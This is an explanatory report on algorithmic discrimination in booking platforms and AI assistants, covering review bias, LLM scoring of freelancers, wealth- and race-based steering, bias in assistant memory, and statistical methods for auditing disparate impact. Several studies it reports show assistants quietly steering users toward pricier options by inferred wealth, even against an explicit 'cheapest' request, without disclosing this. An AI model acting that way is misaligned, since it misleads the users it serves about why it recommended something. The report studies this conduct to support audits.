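These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they support a system of informative reviews and suggest that reviews can't fully make up for passengers' initial misconceptions. Minority drivers also give up some profit while reviews correct those misconceptions. They start with prices an estimated 7.2% below the level that would maximize their immediate profit, compared with 4.7% for other new drivers. More informative reviews narrow the gap partly because they lead new minority drivers to put in 79% more effort.

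The home-services study and Lambin and Palikot's BlaBlaCar study differ on detailed ratings because they concern different mistakes. Customers on the American home-services platform gave biased ratings after the job, and the racial gap disappeared when the platform removed detail from its ratings. Passengers on BlaBlaCar, which had switched from two options to five stars, had biased expectations before the ride and mostly gave good ratings afterward. Lambin and Palikot's model predicts that more informative ratings would shrink the gap there. Extra detail is useful when it describes the service but harmful when it mainly records the customer's prejudice. Specific yes-or-no questions could describe the service while leaving less room for prejudice.

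Lambin and Palikot cite similar evidence from Airbnb experiments by Cui and colleagues. Hosts accepted guests with African American-sounding names 19 percentage points less often, but the gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero when guests had one positive review. Reviews may reduce other biases less. In the restaurant study, racial bias appeared to come from customers' uncertainty about the service, but bias against women seemed to reflect beliefs about status, which better information is less likely to change.

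### Where people live and drive

Using location to decide who gets a service can exclude a group even without ratings. In 2016, Bloomberg compared the areas where Amazon offered free same-day delivery with data on who lived there. In Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as White residents to live in an eligible area. In Boston, Amazon served the neighborhoods around Roxbury, which is mainly Black, but not Roxbury itself. Amazon said that race had played no part and that it had considered factors such as the distance to a warehouse and the number of Prime subscribers nearby. It later extended the service to Roxbury.

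Both of Amazon's reasons make commercial sense. Distance to a warehouse affects the cost of every delivery, but the number of subscribers depends partly on what Amazon has offered before, since people have less reason to subscribe where the service is worse. A cleaning platform would create the same problem if it opened evening slots only in neighborhoods where it already had many customers. The Amazon case is about customers' access to a service, however, so it doesn't show how a platform should choose among workers.

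Where workers choose to work can affect their earnings. Lambin and Palikot cite a study of Uber by Cook and colleagues (2021), which found that women earned roughly 7% less than men. Experience, driving speed and preferences about where to drive explained the whole gap, with no contribution from customer discrimination. A platform that sees such a gap shouldn't assume that its customers or matching software caused it. But drivers can have different reasons for preferring some areas to others. A woman might avoid an area because she feels unsafe there, and a man might avoid it because of traffic, yet their location records could look the same.

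Ride-hailing platforms can also reduce the effect of drivers' prejudice by rematching riders with other drivers, a finding Lambin and Palikot attribute to Cobb and colleagues (2024). If a cleaner rejects a customer, a booking agent could similarly find another cleaner, though the customer might still have to wait longer.

### Getting the first booking

Reviews can help workers only after their first booking. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* that a language model that ranks workers may make that first booking harder to get. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model that a large European freelance marketplace used, rate 10,800 invented software developers for 16 projects. The model scored each match out of 10 for the developer's chance of being hired. They varied the developers' skills, experience, prices, names and platform history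 independently to estimate the effect of each.

Having no history on the platform lowered a developer's score by 1.2 points compared with a strong reputation. One completed project reduced the penalty to 0.56 points. Knowing a close substitute for the required technology, instead of the technology itself, lowered the score by only 0.3 points. A newcomer with exactly the right skills would therefore typically score lower than someone with one completed project who knew only a close substitute, and who would lose 0.56 + 0.3 = 0.86 points.

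Arabic-sounding names had almost no effect on average, but they added 0.068 points to the much larger penalty that all developers without a history received. This difference could matter more if the model compares people directly, because demographic characteristics had a stronger influence when the researchers asked for rankings instead of separate scores. The study covered only one model, and newer ones may behave differently.

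A ranking that rewards past bookings can preserve a bias after its cause is gone. Suppose ten White and ten Black cleaners, all equally good, join a platform that has ten jobs a week. In the first week, a slight bias leads the booking agent to give six jobs to White cleaners and four to Black cleaners. The platform's engineers then fix the bias. If the agent scores cleaners as Gemini scored the developers, those who worked in the first week now lead the others by 1.2 − 0.56 = 0.64 points. The same ten people keep getting the jobs as long as their reviews are good. The impact ratio stays at 40% / 60% = 0.67, and the other ten never get to show that they are equally good.

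During the period Lambin and Palikot studied, BlaBlaCar listed rides by departure time, so drivers without reviews could appear at the top, and some passengers would risk booking with them. If the platform had sorted rides by number of reviews, the same reputation system might have helped established drivers keep their lead. Even without such a ranking, minority users can fall behind, since earlier research cited by Lambin and Palikot found that they collect ratings more slowly.

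Clinics can have a similar feedback loop without reviews. In *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*, Samorani suggests that patients who wait a long time may become less engaged and miss more appointments. The model would then correctly predict a higher no-show risk for them and give them another slot with a long wait.

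## Do AI assistants act on traits they infer about people?

Clinics and delivery companies decide in advance which records their scheduling software uses, but a personal assistant built on a language model may have access to the user's whole inbox and calendar, and it chooses what to look up before it recommends a flight or books a cleaner. What it reads can change the recommendation even when the request is neutral, so a request filter has nothing to block. The best evidence concerns wealth. There is less evidence on race and sex, and none of it comes from booking agents.

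### Thirty-two users called Alex

In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families as shopping assistants. The models recommended flights from Denver to Chicago, health insurance plans in Colorado, and PhD programs in computer science. Each catalog held 200 options at fixed prices, so an assistant controlled only which five it recommended.

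The researchers invented 32 users, all named Alex so that names couldn't affect the results. There was one user for each combination of five attributes with two levels each: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighborhood. Each user made the same requests, which asked for any suitable option, the cheapest, the best, or one within a strict limit such as "Under $200".

What varied was how much the assistant could find out about the user, in 14 conditions:

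- In one, it had no personal information.
- In one, the prompt contained the user's whole profile.
- In six, it could look up the profile with a tool. One of these gave full access, and each of the others withheld one attribute.
- In six, it saw the subject lines of ten emails and could open none, two, four, six, eight or all of them.

The researchers measured the average price of the five recommendations. The gap is the average for the 16 users with strong finances minus the average for the 16 with weak finances. With full access to the profile, 8 of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to the wealthier users in every kind of purchase for which they gave enough valid answers. The gaps for some of the models were large:

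| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | PhD programs, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

For flights and insurance, the gap came mostly from higher prices for wealthier users. Giving the assistant personal information about the user, rather than none, raised the average flight price by $85 for wealthier users and lowered it by $51 for poorer users. For insurance, the average price rose by $172 for wealthier users and fell by $14 for poorer users.

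Looking up a user's finances doesn't always lead to steering. GPT-5-nano looked them up in 87% of runs with full profile access, yet its flight gap was only $13. Qwen3.5-9B looked them up in 95% of runs and had a gap of $138. Priyanshu and colleagues didn't investigate why the two models differed.

### "Find the cheapest"

A wealthy traveler may well want a better seat, so a price gap after a neutral request doesn't prove that the assistant did anything wrong. A gap is harder to excuse when the user has asked for the cheapest option. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights that averaged $336 for wealthier users and $128 for poorer ones, a gap of $208, compared with $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. In one run, an assistant read three emails about the user's finances and suggested a $601 business-class seat, although the user wanted the most affordable fare and the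 catalog had a $91 ticket. The models rarely mentioned that they had weighed anything besides price.

Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that a model interprets "cheapest" as "cheap for this particular user". A dollar limit is less open to interpretation, and using one brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Someone booking a cleaner would probably do better to write "under $30 an hour" than "not too expensive".

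### What the assistants found in the inbox

The flight gap persisted when the assistants had no profile but could read all ten emails, though it was on average about a third of its size with full profile access. When the assistants saw only subject lines, no model showed a significant gap, because the researchers had given richer and poorer users the same subject lines.

The gap was sometimes larger when assistants read fewer emails. Claude Opus 4.8 had a flight gap of $248 when it could open only two emails and $59 when it could open the whole inbox. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap fell from $175 to $91. Priyanshu and colleagues think the later emails diluted the first impression, since Gemini opened the two emails about money first in 97% of its two-email runs. A user who limits how many messages an assistant can open may therefore be steered more, if those messages are the most revealing.

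The assistants hardly had to infer wealth in some cases, because one of the emails about money was a tax filing that mentioned either $847,000 in capital gains or $31,400 in wages. The result shows that they used information from one part of a person's life for an unrelated purchase, but not how well they could have guessed wealth from weaker clues, such as a newsletter subscription.

### Withholding one attribute at a time

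The conditions that withheld one attribute are the closest to unawareness. These are the insurance gaps, in dollars a month, for three of the models:

| Attribute withheld | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 122 | 284 | 217 |
| Finances | −14 | −9 | −3 |
| Employment | 171 | 317 | 246 |
| Health | 126 | 323 | 219 |
| Life events | 124 | 287 | 232 |
| Neighborhood | 131 | 317 | 236 |

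Withholding the user's financial information almost eliminated the gap, but withholding their employment information widened it. GPT-5.5's gap grew by 40%, from $122 to $171. That increase was unusually large, but withholding employment information widened the flight gap in 12 of the 13 models.

It may seem odd that an assistant treats rich and poor users more differently when it knows less about them. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that the models gave more weight to whatever information remained. A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose an assistant picks a flight price by averaging two figures, one suggested by the user's finances and one by the user's job. Strong finances suggest $600 and weak ones $200. An executive job suggests $600 and an hourly job $200. If the assistant can see only one of the two, it uses that figure alone. Half the users in each financial group are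 executives, as in the experiment:

| What the assistant sees | Average for wealthier users | Average for poorer users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finances and job | $500 | $300 | $200 |
| Finances only | $600 | $200 | $400 |
| Job only | $400 | $400 | $0 |

Hiding the job doubles the price gap between wealthy and poor users, because a modest job no longer lowers the price for some wealthy users and an executive job no longer raises it for some poor ones.

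The last row shows a problem with the experiment's most encouraging result. Priyanshu and colleagues created exactly one user for each combination of attributes, so a user's job did not predict their finances. When they withheld finances, the gap had to fall to about zero, even if the assistants kept recommending expensive flights to every executive. Outside the experiment, executives usually have more money. Suppose 80% of the wealthier users and 20% of the poorer ones are executives. The assistant in the example would then produce a gap of $320 when it sees both attributes and $240 when it sees only the job, so hiding users' finances would remove only a quarter of the gap.

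Priyanshu and colleagues argue that withholding attributes is not enough, because other details can reveal them. They are probably right about real inboxes, but their study's design couldn't test this. The study did show that withholding the wrong field can backfire. If a platform hides only its cleaners' ages, for example, the agent might rely more on their work history.

### From wealth to protected traits

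Discrimination law generally doesn't treat wealth as a protected trait, so steering richer people toward more expensive flights isn't usually unlawful discrimination. The experiment used made-up users, only two levels of wealth and one request per conversation, and it didn't test an instruction not to profile the user. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the version of ChatGPT tested differs from its consumer shopping product.

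Steering by wealth can still produce differences between protected groups. If 50% of one group and 30% of another have profiles that look wealthy, a $198 gap between the flights recommended to rich and poor users would make the groups' average recommendations differ by about $40 (0.2 × $198). The group with fewer wealthy-looking profiles might be better off with cheaper flights, but it might also see fewer health insurance plans with good coverage, since the assistants tended to recommend lower deductibles and broader coverage to wealthier users.

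An assistant may also use a protected trait to guess wealth. SmarterArticles' *Same Question, Smaller Answer* (2026) describes a benchmark in which Kriti Mahajan asked GPT-4o for financial advice on behalf of fictional people in India. The prompts didn't mention how much money anyone had, so the model had to estimate it. It estimated that men had 60.1% more in combined wealth, income and savings than otherwise comparable women. It projected that men would still have 46.8% more after its advice.

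An assistant that combined the two behaviors would recommend cheaper options to women because it assumed they had less money. No single experiment has tested both behaviors together, and GPT-4o is an old model. Even if the assumption were accurate on average, it would be wrong for many women, and a woman who received only budget suggestions could not tell why.

In these experiments, the assistants' advice affected the user, but in the cleaning example the people at risk are mainly the cleaners. A cleaning agent that steered users by wealth could affect both users and cleaners. It might send customers it assumed were wealthier to the most expensive cleaners and everyone else to the newest ones, so a cleaner's customers and pay would depend on those assumptions.

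A business may have a reason to steer users, but Priyanshu and colleagues didn't give their assistants one. View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* describes a test in which the instructions gave models an incentive to promote a sponsored flight. Several current models recommended it even when it was worse for the user, and some steered wealthier-sounding users toward more expensive options.

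### Race and the meaning of a "good area"

Assistants can also treat users differently by race, at least when the prompt states it. In a 2024 audit, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for housing recommendations. As Samad and colleagues summarize the audit, GPT-4 consistently steered Black and White people toward neighborhoods where their own race was the majority, particularly in more segregated cities. It often directed people with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, to areas with fewer opportunities. When the prompt didn't mention race, the recommendations most resembled those for White people.

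Samad and colleagues audited seven models for the National Fair Housing Alliance by having each play a real estate agent advising a homebuyer from another state. Some prompts also gave the buyer ordinary preferences, such as a family home with a garage and a yard, or a quiet area with good schools, parks and a strong sense of safety and community. For each city, the researchers checked whether a model more often recommended ZIP codes with more residents of the buyer's race.

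Seven models and four cities give 28 combinations for each group of buyers. Tallying the statistically significant results shows how preferences changed the steering:

| Buyer's race or ethnicity | Toward own group, no preferences | Toward own group, with preferences | Away from own group, no preferences | Away from own group, with preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 6 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Hispanic | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
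| White | 6 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Adding buyers' preferences raised the number of significant results from 18 to 25 out of 84. Chance would produce about four at the usual 5% threshold. The number of results in which a model steered buyers toward their own group stayed at 17, so the whole increase came from results in which a model steered them away from it. In New York, for example, Grok 2 favored ZIP codes with more Hispanic residents when its only information about the buyer was that they were Hispanic, but favored ZIP codes with fewer when it also had their preferences.

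These correlations don't necessarily mean that the models treated buyers differently. If a model recommended the same mostly White ZIP codes to everyone who asked for "good schools" and "safety", it would seem to steer White buyers toward their own group and Hispanic buyers away from theirs. Its recommendations might still reflect a harmful stereotype about neighborhoods, but they wouldn't be a response to the buyer's race. The Chicago results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet are better evidence of unequal treatment, because the models recommended different areas to Black families than to other families with the same preferences.

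The audit doesn't show that models act on a race they have inferred, because its prompts stated the buyer's race. Models can treat a stated identity differently from one they deduce, so hidden cues may not have the same effect. The models were also old by 2026 and had no internet access. The way they interpreted vague preferences could still carry over to bookings. A customer who asks for a "reliable, friendly" cleaner leaves the agent to decide what those words mean, and it could decide differently for different customers.

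### "No preference" on a dating app

An assistant could also learn a bias from people's choices, even if no one states it. The dating app Coffee Meets Bagel selected one potential match a day for each user and let users say which ethnicities they preferred. BuzzFeed News described an Arab woman who chose "no preference", but the app kept showing her men who appeared to be Arab or Muslim. Other users reported similar experiences. AI Incident Database's *Coffee Meets Bagel* dates the incident to July 2013.

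The company gave two explanations. Customer service said that the app showed people without a preference to users who strongly preferred their ethnicity. If many Arab men asked for Arab women, the few Arab women on the app would mostly see those men. The company also said that people who choose "no preference" tend to like members of their own group anyway. Co-founder Dawoon Kang said that the app used such data to maximize connections until it had enough data about the individual.

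So the app had applied other people's preferences to this woman when it had little information about hers, and hadn't necessarily learned any bias of her own. A booking agent could do the same to a new customer by assuming that she will want the cleaners her neighbors book. Her later choices might then seem to confirm the assumption, because she could choose only from the cleaners the agent had shown her.

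This evidence consists of anecdotes and the company's own statements, with no figures on how often users saw matches of their own ethnicity. The woman had told the app her ethnicity, so it didn't have to infer it. But "no preference" is a neutral request that any request filter would have accepted.

### Learning a preference from past choices

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a booking agent learns to avoid a group from a customer's past bookings, though a tester could plant such histories. The closest test comes from hiring, where Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2025, *From Personalization to Prejudice*) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models to build an agent that searched for job candidates and remembered each recruiter's past picks. They simulated 1,000 recruiters, whose chances of picking a man or a woman matched each gender's share of the profession.

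Before searching, the agent rewrote the recruiter's request to fit these histories, and 60.5% of the rewritten requests mentioned a gender preference that nobody had expressed. A filter that checks only what the recruiter types will miss a discriminatory request that the agent writes afterward. A platform could also run the filter on the rewritten requests, which might have caught more than half of them in this experiment.

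In the cleanest test, the agent used what it remembered about the recruiter to reorder a list of ten men and ten women for each job. Gharat and colleagues measured each sex's share of attention, giving higher positions more weight because people notice them more. Reordering raised men's share from 53% to 58% when the recruiter had previously picked men, and lowered it from 52% to 40% when the recruiter had picked women. Having equal numbers of men and women on the list therefore didn't stop the agent from favoring one sex at the top.

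When the agent used remembered preferences, including gender, at every stage, men's share was 69% for recruiters who had picked men and 21% for those who had picked women. Part of that difference reflects the professions the recruiters were hiring for. After the researchers removed explicit signs of gender from the histories and the candidates' biographies, the shares were 56% and 40%. However, words such as "actress" and "waitress" remained, and they reveal gender almost as clearly as a label.

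This agent would probably have looked good to someone judging how well it served recruiters. Its top candidates scored 0.52 for similarity to the recruiter's earlier picks, compared with 0.41 for an agent without a memory. That score rewards the agent for repeating past choices, whatever the reason for them. A booking agent that maximizes repeat bookings would have a similar incentive.

The simulated recruiters weren't prejudiced, however. They picked men and women in proportion to their share of each profession, and the agent took this for a preference. An agent that books cleaners could make the same mistake about an unprejudiced customer who has booked three White cleaners because most cleaners nearby are White.

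Users can also reveal a bias through remarks. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, simulated 100 exchanges between a user and an assistant with a memory. Some of the user's ordinary questions included a prejudiced aside, such as blaming a work setback on a particular group. At regular intervals, the assistant scored people from 0 to 100 on matters such as pay or trustworthiness. The people had identical qualifications but differed in a trait such as race, age or religion. The researchers measured bias as the standard deviation of the groups' average scores, which is zero if the averages are equal.

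When 30% of the questions contained asides, this measure rose over 80 exchanges by 5.65 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 but only 0.72 points for Claude Haiku 3, both using the same memory system. It also changed little for GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, so the danger depends heavily on the model. A standing instruction to remain neutral helped only slightly, reducing DeepSeek's increase with another memory system from 2.31 to 2.21 points.

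The bias could also spread from one trait to another. When the asides concerned only one trait, bias about the other traits increased in 70% of comparisons. For example, remarks that poor people are unreliable often led to lower scores for racial minorities in hiring tasks. A customer's complaints about "cheap" cleaners might similarly make an assistant's ranking of cleaners more racially biased, although Ma and colleagues didn't test bookings.

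An assistant may also apply a harmless preference where it isn't relevant. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, tested whether models can tell when a remembered preference is irrelevant. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to fall asleep to. People correctly ignored irrelevant preferences 86% of the time. The four models tested did so between 6% and 38% of the time (12% for GPT-5), even though the prompt told them to judge whether each preference applied.

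The preferences in this test were about things like music rather than protected traits, but the failure to set a preference aside where it doesn't apply also matters for bookings. Suppose a customer once asked for a Spanish-speaking cleaner for her mother's apartment. If the assistant remembers this as a general preference, it could keep favoring Spanish speakers for the customer's own home, and cleaners who don't speak Spanish would lose work because of a request that was reasonable when she made it.

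## How do auditors find disparate impact in booking records?

The experiments on AI assistants used invented people and mostly concerned shopping, housing and hiring. A platform with real bookings can check its own agent by counting who got them. An audit for disparate impact compares results, so the auditor doesn't need to know what customers typed or how the agent ranks people. It has six steps:

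1. Choose the outcome to compare, such as offers, bookings, waiting time or rank in a list.
2. Decide who was eligible for it.
3. Find out or estimate which group each person belongs to.
4. Compare the groups' rates.
5. Check whether chance could explain the gap.
6. Ask which factors might justify the gap.

The arithmetic is fairly simple, but the choices around it can make the same agent look fair or unfair.

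### Choosing the outcome and the eligible people

Suppose a platform has 100 White and 100 Black cleaners, and its agent offers a job to 40 of each. The impact ratio for offers is 1.0. But the Black cleaners' offers are mostly for short jobs far from home, so only 20 of them accept, compared with 36 of the White cleaners. The ratio for bookings is 20 / 36 = 0.56. The agent contributed to this gap by choosing which jobs to offer, even if the platform argues that the cleaners chose to decline. Auditors should therefore compare both offers and bookings, as well as hours and pay if the records allow.

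The outcome an auditor should compare depends on the service. Nearly every patient at a clinic eventually gets an appointment, so booking rates would reveal little about disparities there. The racial gap in the overbooking study appeared in waiting times. If an agent shows customers a list to pick from, the auditor can compare how often members of each group appear near the top.

A selection rate also depends on which cleaners the auditor counts. Counting everyone who ever signed up would include cleaners who have left. Counting only the people the agent scored could hide a disparity that arose before scoring. Suppose the agent considers only cleaners within five miles of the customer, which keeps 80 of the 100 White cleaners and 50 of the 100 Black ones, and then books a fifth of each remaining group. Among the cleaners it considered, the ratio of the Black selection rate to the White rate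 is 1.0. Among all 200, the rates are 10% and 16%, a ratio of 0.63.

The distance limit may be reasonable, but no one can judge that until the auditor sees its effect. In *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"*, the National Women's Law Center, an American advocacy group, lists limits on commuting distance among the policies that can keep out workers who could do the job. Calculating the rates at every stage shows where a gap begins.

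Cleaners also offer different hours. An auditor can allow for this by checking who was free for each request. If five cleaners were free for a job and two of them were Black, a random choice would give Black cleaners 0.4 of a booking on average. Adding up these fractions over all requests gives the expected number of bookings for Black cleaners. If that number is 700 out of 2,000, random choices would usually produce a total within about 40 of it, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for a total of 600.

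### Estimating race from names and addresses

The most reliable way to learn people's race is to ask them, while keeping the answers away from the agent. Large American employers have had to collect similar data since 1966 because they must report their workforce by race and sex every year. Greene (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July to propose ending the requirement. The commission argued that it doesn't need the data to enforce the law and that collecting it may promote discrimination. The reports count employees in ten broad job categories, so they don't show who gets which shifts. But if the requirement ends, fewer companies may have data on race to combine with their scheduling records.

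Lenders often lack such data and estimate race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with census figures on the race of people who have a given surname, then updates them with the person's address:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

The symbol ∝ means that the results must be scaled to add up to 1. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White, leaving other groups aside. If a Black person is four times as likely as a White person to live in the cleaner's area, the odds that the cleaner is Black rise from 40:60 to 160:60, a probability of 73%. For someone with the same surname in an area where a White person is four times as likely to live, the odds are 40:240, a probability of 14%.

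BISG assumes that surname and area are independent among people of the same race. This assumption fails if, for example, Vietnamese Americans live in different neighborhoods from other Asian Americans. The method also does not estimate sex, religion or disability.

Its errors usually blur the difference between groups. Take two equally large groups in which the agent books 20% of White cleaners and 12% of Black cleaners. The auditor doesn't know anyone's race, so each cleaner counts toward both groups in proportion to the estimated probabilities. The table shows what the auditor would find with a good estimate and with a crude one, assuming that the errors have nothing to do with who gets booked:

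| Average estimated probability of being Black | Black rate | White rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True race known | 12.0% | 20.0% | 0.60 |
| 0.9 for Black cleaners, 0.1 for White | 12.8% | 19.2% | 0.67 |
| 0.7 for Black cleaners, 0.3 for White | 14.4% | 17.6% | 0.82 |

The crude estimate makes a serious disparity look minor. Sharma suggests measuring the two averages on a sample of people whose race is known. In this example, the auditor could divide the apparent gap of 3.2 percentage points by the difference between the averages, 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, to recover the true gap of 8 points.

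Errors in inferring race can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose a city has equal numbers of cleaners on its north and south sides. Those in the north are 70% White and 30% Black, and those in the south are 30% White and 70% Black. The agent books 30% of northern cleaners and 10% of southern ones, whatever their race. The true booking rates are 24% for White cleaners and 16% for Black cleaners, a ratio of 0.67. An auditor who labels everyone with the likelier race for their area would compare 30% with 10% and report a ratio of 0.33.

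Keeping the probabilities instead of assigning each person a single race would avoid that mistake here. But Sharma warns that estimates based on addresses can't reliably test whether an address is a proxy for race. A cleaning platform will often want to test that, so it has good reason to ask at least a sample of its cleaners for their race.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known standard for comparing rates is the four-fifths rule. California adopted it in 1972, and US federal agencies included it in their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The first example, with 60 White and 40 Black cleaners, has a ratio of 0.6 and would fail the rule.

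The EEOC plans to repeal its part of these guidelines. National Law Review reports that the commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and that the repeal would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Auditors can still calculate the ratio, but they shouldn't rely on it alone.

The four-fifths rule ignores the number of people in each group, so it can flag chance differences between small groups and miss real disparities between large ones. If an agent treats two groups of 50 identically and gives everyone a 20% chance of a booking, one group or the other will fall below the four-fifths line by chance about 56% of the time. If an agent books 50% of 5,000 White cleaners and 42% of 5,000 Black cleaners, the ratio is 0.84, which passes, even though 400 fewer Black cleaners get work and chance is very unlikely to produce such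 a gap.

The answer also depends on whether the auditor counts successes or failures. If 98% of White cleaners and 90% of Black cleaners get at least one booking a month, the ratio of the Black success rate to the White one is 0.92, but Black cleaners are five times as likely to get no bookings (10% versus 2%).

The ratio also doesn't measure how biased an agent is. In the earlier illustration, the same 0.05-star bias produced ratios from 0.67 to 0.35, depending only on how selective the agent was. A platform could improve its ratio by booking more people without changing the bias in its ratings.

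### How many people an audit needs

An auditor tests for chance by calculating how often a gap this large would appear if the agent treated both groups alike. For the 60 White and 40 Black cleaners, a standard test of two proportions gives a probability of 4.7%, just under the usual 5% limit. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives 6.3%. So with only 100 people, even an impact ratio of 0.6 leaves real doubt about whether the gap is due to chance.

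The auditor should work out the necessary sample beforehand. For two groups of equal size with selection rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. For rates of 20% and 16%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1344) / 0.0016, or about 1,440 people per group.

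| Selection rates | Impact ratio | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 0.80 | about 380 |
| 20% and 16% | 0.80 | about 1,440 |
| 5% and 4% | 0.80 | about 6,700 |
| 20% and 10% | 0.50 | about 200 |

Many local platforms don't have 1,440 cleaners in each group. If a small platform finds no significant gap, it may have too little data to detect one, so it should report the range of gaps that its data can't rule out.

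Repeat bookings of the same cleaner are not independent evidence, even when pooled over a year, because the agent may keep booking her for the same reason. The auditor can account for this by shuffling the race labels among the cleaners thousands of times, keeping each cleaner's bookings together, and counting how often a gap as large as the real one appears in the shuffled data.

Testing more cities produces more false alarms. An auditor who tests 20 cities at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if the agent is fair everywhere.

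### When an explanation hides the discrimination

A gap that chance can't explain may still have a legitimate reason. Auditors usually look for one by controlling for a factor, which means comparing people who are alike on that factor. This works badly if the factor itself already reflects the discrimination.

Take 100 White and 100 Black cleaners who do equally good work. Because of customers' bias, more of the White cleaners have high ratings, and the agent uses nothing but ratings:

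| Rating | White cleaners | Black cleaners | Share the agent books |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 40 | 40% of each group |
| Low | 40 | 60 | 10% of each group |

The agent books 24 + 4 = 28 White cleaners and 16 + 6 = 22 Black cleaners, a Black-to-White ratio of 0.79. The gap disappears once the auditor controls for ratings. The auditor could then truthfully report that the agent treats equally rated cleaners the same, even though the whole disparity comes from prejudiced ratings.

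The two rows could instead be two cities, one with many customers and one with few. The numbers would be the same, but controlling for city would make sense, because a cleaner can't take jobs in a city hundreds of miles away. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor has to know where the factor came from, which the table doesn't show.

Controlling for ratings can even make a fair agent look biased. An agent that corrected for the 0.05-star bias would book a Black cleaner rated 4.76 ahead of a White cleaner rated 4.80. Both groups would get the same share of bookings overall, but among cleaners with equal ratings, Black cleaners would get more bookings, so an audit that controlled for ratings would report discrimination against White cleaners.

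Controlling for experience or available hours has similar problems, because both can reflect how the agent treated cleaners before. An agent that favored White cleaners last year also gave them more experience, and a Black cleaner who never gets booked on Thursdays may stop offering to work that day.

A sensible auditor reports the raw gap and then adds the controls one at a time. If the gap remains after controlling for hours and distance but disappears after controlling for ratings, the ratings need their own audit. The platform could compare them with arrival times, which depend less on what customers think of the cleaner.

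### Testing features for proxies

Comparing outcomes shows that a gap exists, but not always which data produced it. Sharma's paper, published in November 2026, offers a way to find suspicious features, called the distributional proxy test. The auditor divides a feature's values into regions, such as individual zip codes or ten equal slices of a number, and calculates the protected group's share of the people in each. If the largest share reaches a threshold T, the feature counts as a proxy:

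T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of everyone in the data. B is the Bayes factor, which is how common a region is among members of the group divided by how common it is among everyone else. The auditor decides how large B must be to cause concern, and Sharma uses 19 as an example. With B = 19, the threshold for a group that makes up 20% of the data is 3.8 / 4.6, or about 83%.

The threshold changes with the size of the group so that the test requires equally strong evidence for each. A fixed threshold of 95% would require a Bayes factor of 19 for a group that makes up half the data, but about 614 for one that makes up 3%, so proxies for small minorities would nearly always pass. With the Bayes factor set at 19, the threshold for the smaller group falls to 37%.

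The test can also find a feature value that reveals group membership even when an average would hide it. In one of Sharma's simulations, members of the group were concentrated in a single range of a feature. The feature's correlation with the group was only 0.02, but the group made up 91% of the most revealing region. A platform that screened its data for high correlations would have kept the feature, and a flexible model could have used it to single out the group's members.

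Companies usually delete a feature once they identify it as a proxy, which also removes any useful information it held. Sharma instead proposes an adjuster that calculates a correction for each person from the other features and adds it to the feature's original value. The adjuster is trained to make the feature reveal less about the protected trait while keeping the corrections small. Training requires data on that trait, but the finished adjuster doesn't use it.

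Sharma tried this on Californian income data. People whom the census records as "some other race" made up 12% of the data but 29% of those without a high school diploma. One version of the adjuster reduced the largest share to 16% and kept about three-quarters of the accuracy gained by using education to predict income. Random noise that reduced the share to 20% eliminated that gain.

The adjuster protects people less than these figures suggest. If a cleaner's original value is 7 and the correction is −2, the agent receives 5. But the correction depends only on features that the agent also receives, so a flexible enough model could learn the correction and reverse it to recover the 7. Although the adjusted feature reveals less by itself, the data as a whole reveal as much as before, which may partly explain why the predictions stayed accurate. Upstart, the lending company that employs Sharma,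 funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. The experiments used simulated and public data, none of it about bookings.

The test can also miss proxies formed by a combination of features, as Sharma acknowledges, because it examines one feature at a time. In the earlier example, each of the three features had a Bayes factor of 3, far below 19, so all three would pass. If the features are independent within each group, their combined Bayes factor is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. For a group that makes up 30% of providers, someone with all three features has a 92% probability of belonging to it, which exceeds the 89% threshold. An auditor could test combinations by training a model to predict the trait from all the data the platform holds. But with detailed records, the model would probably predict the trait well, and the auditor still wouldn't know which feature to fix.

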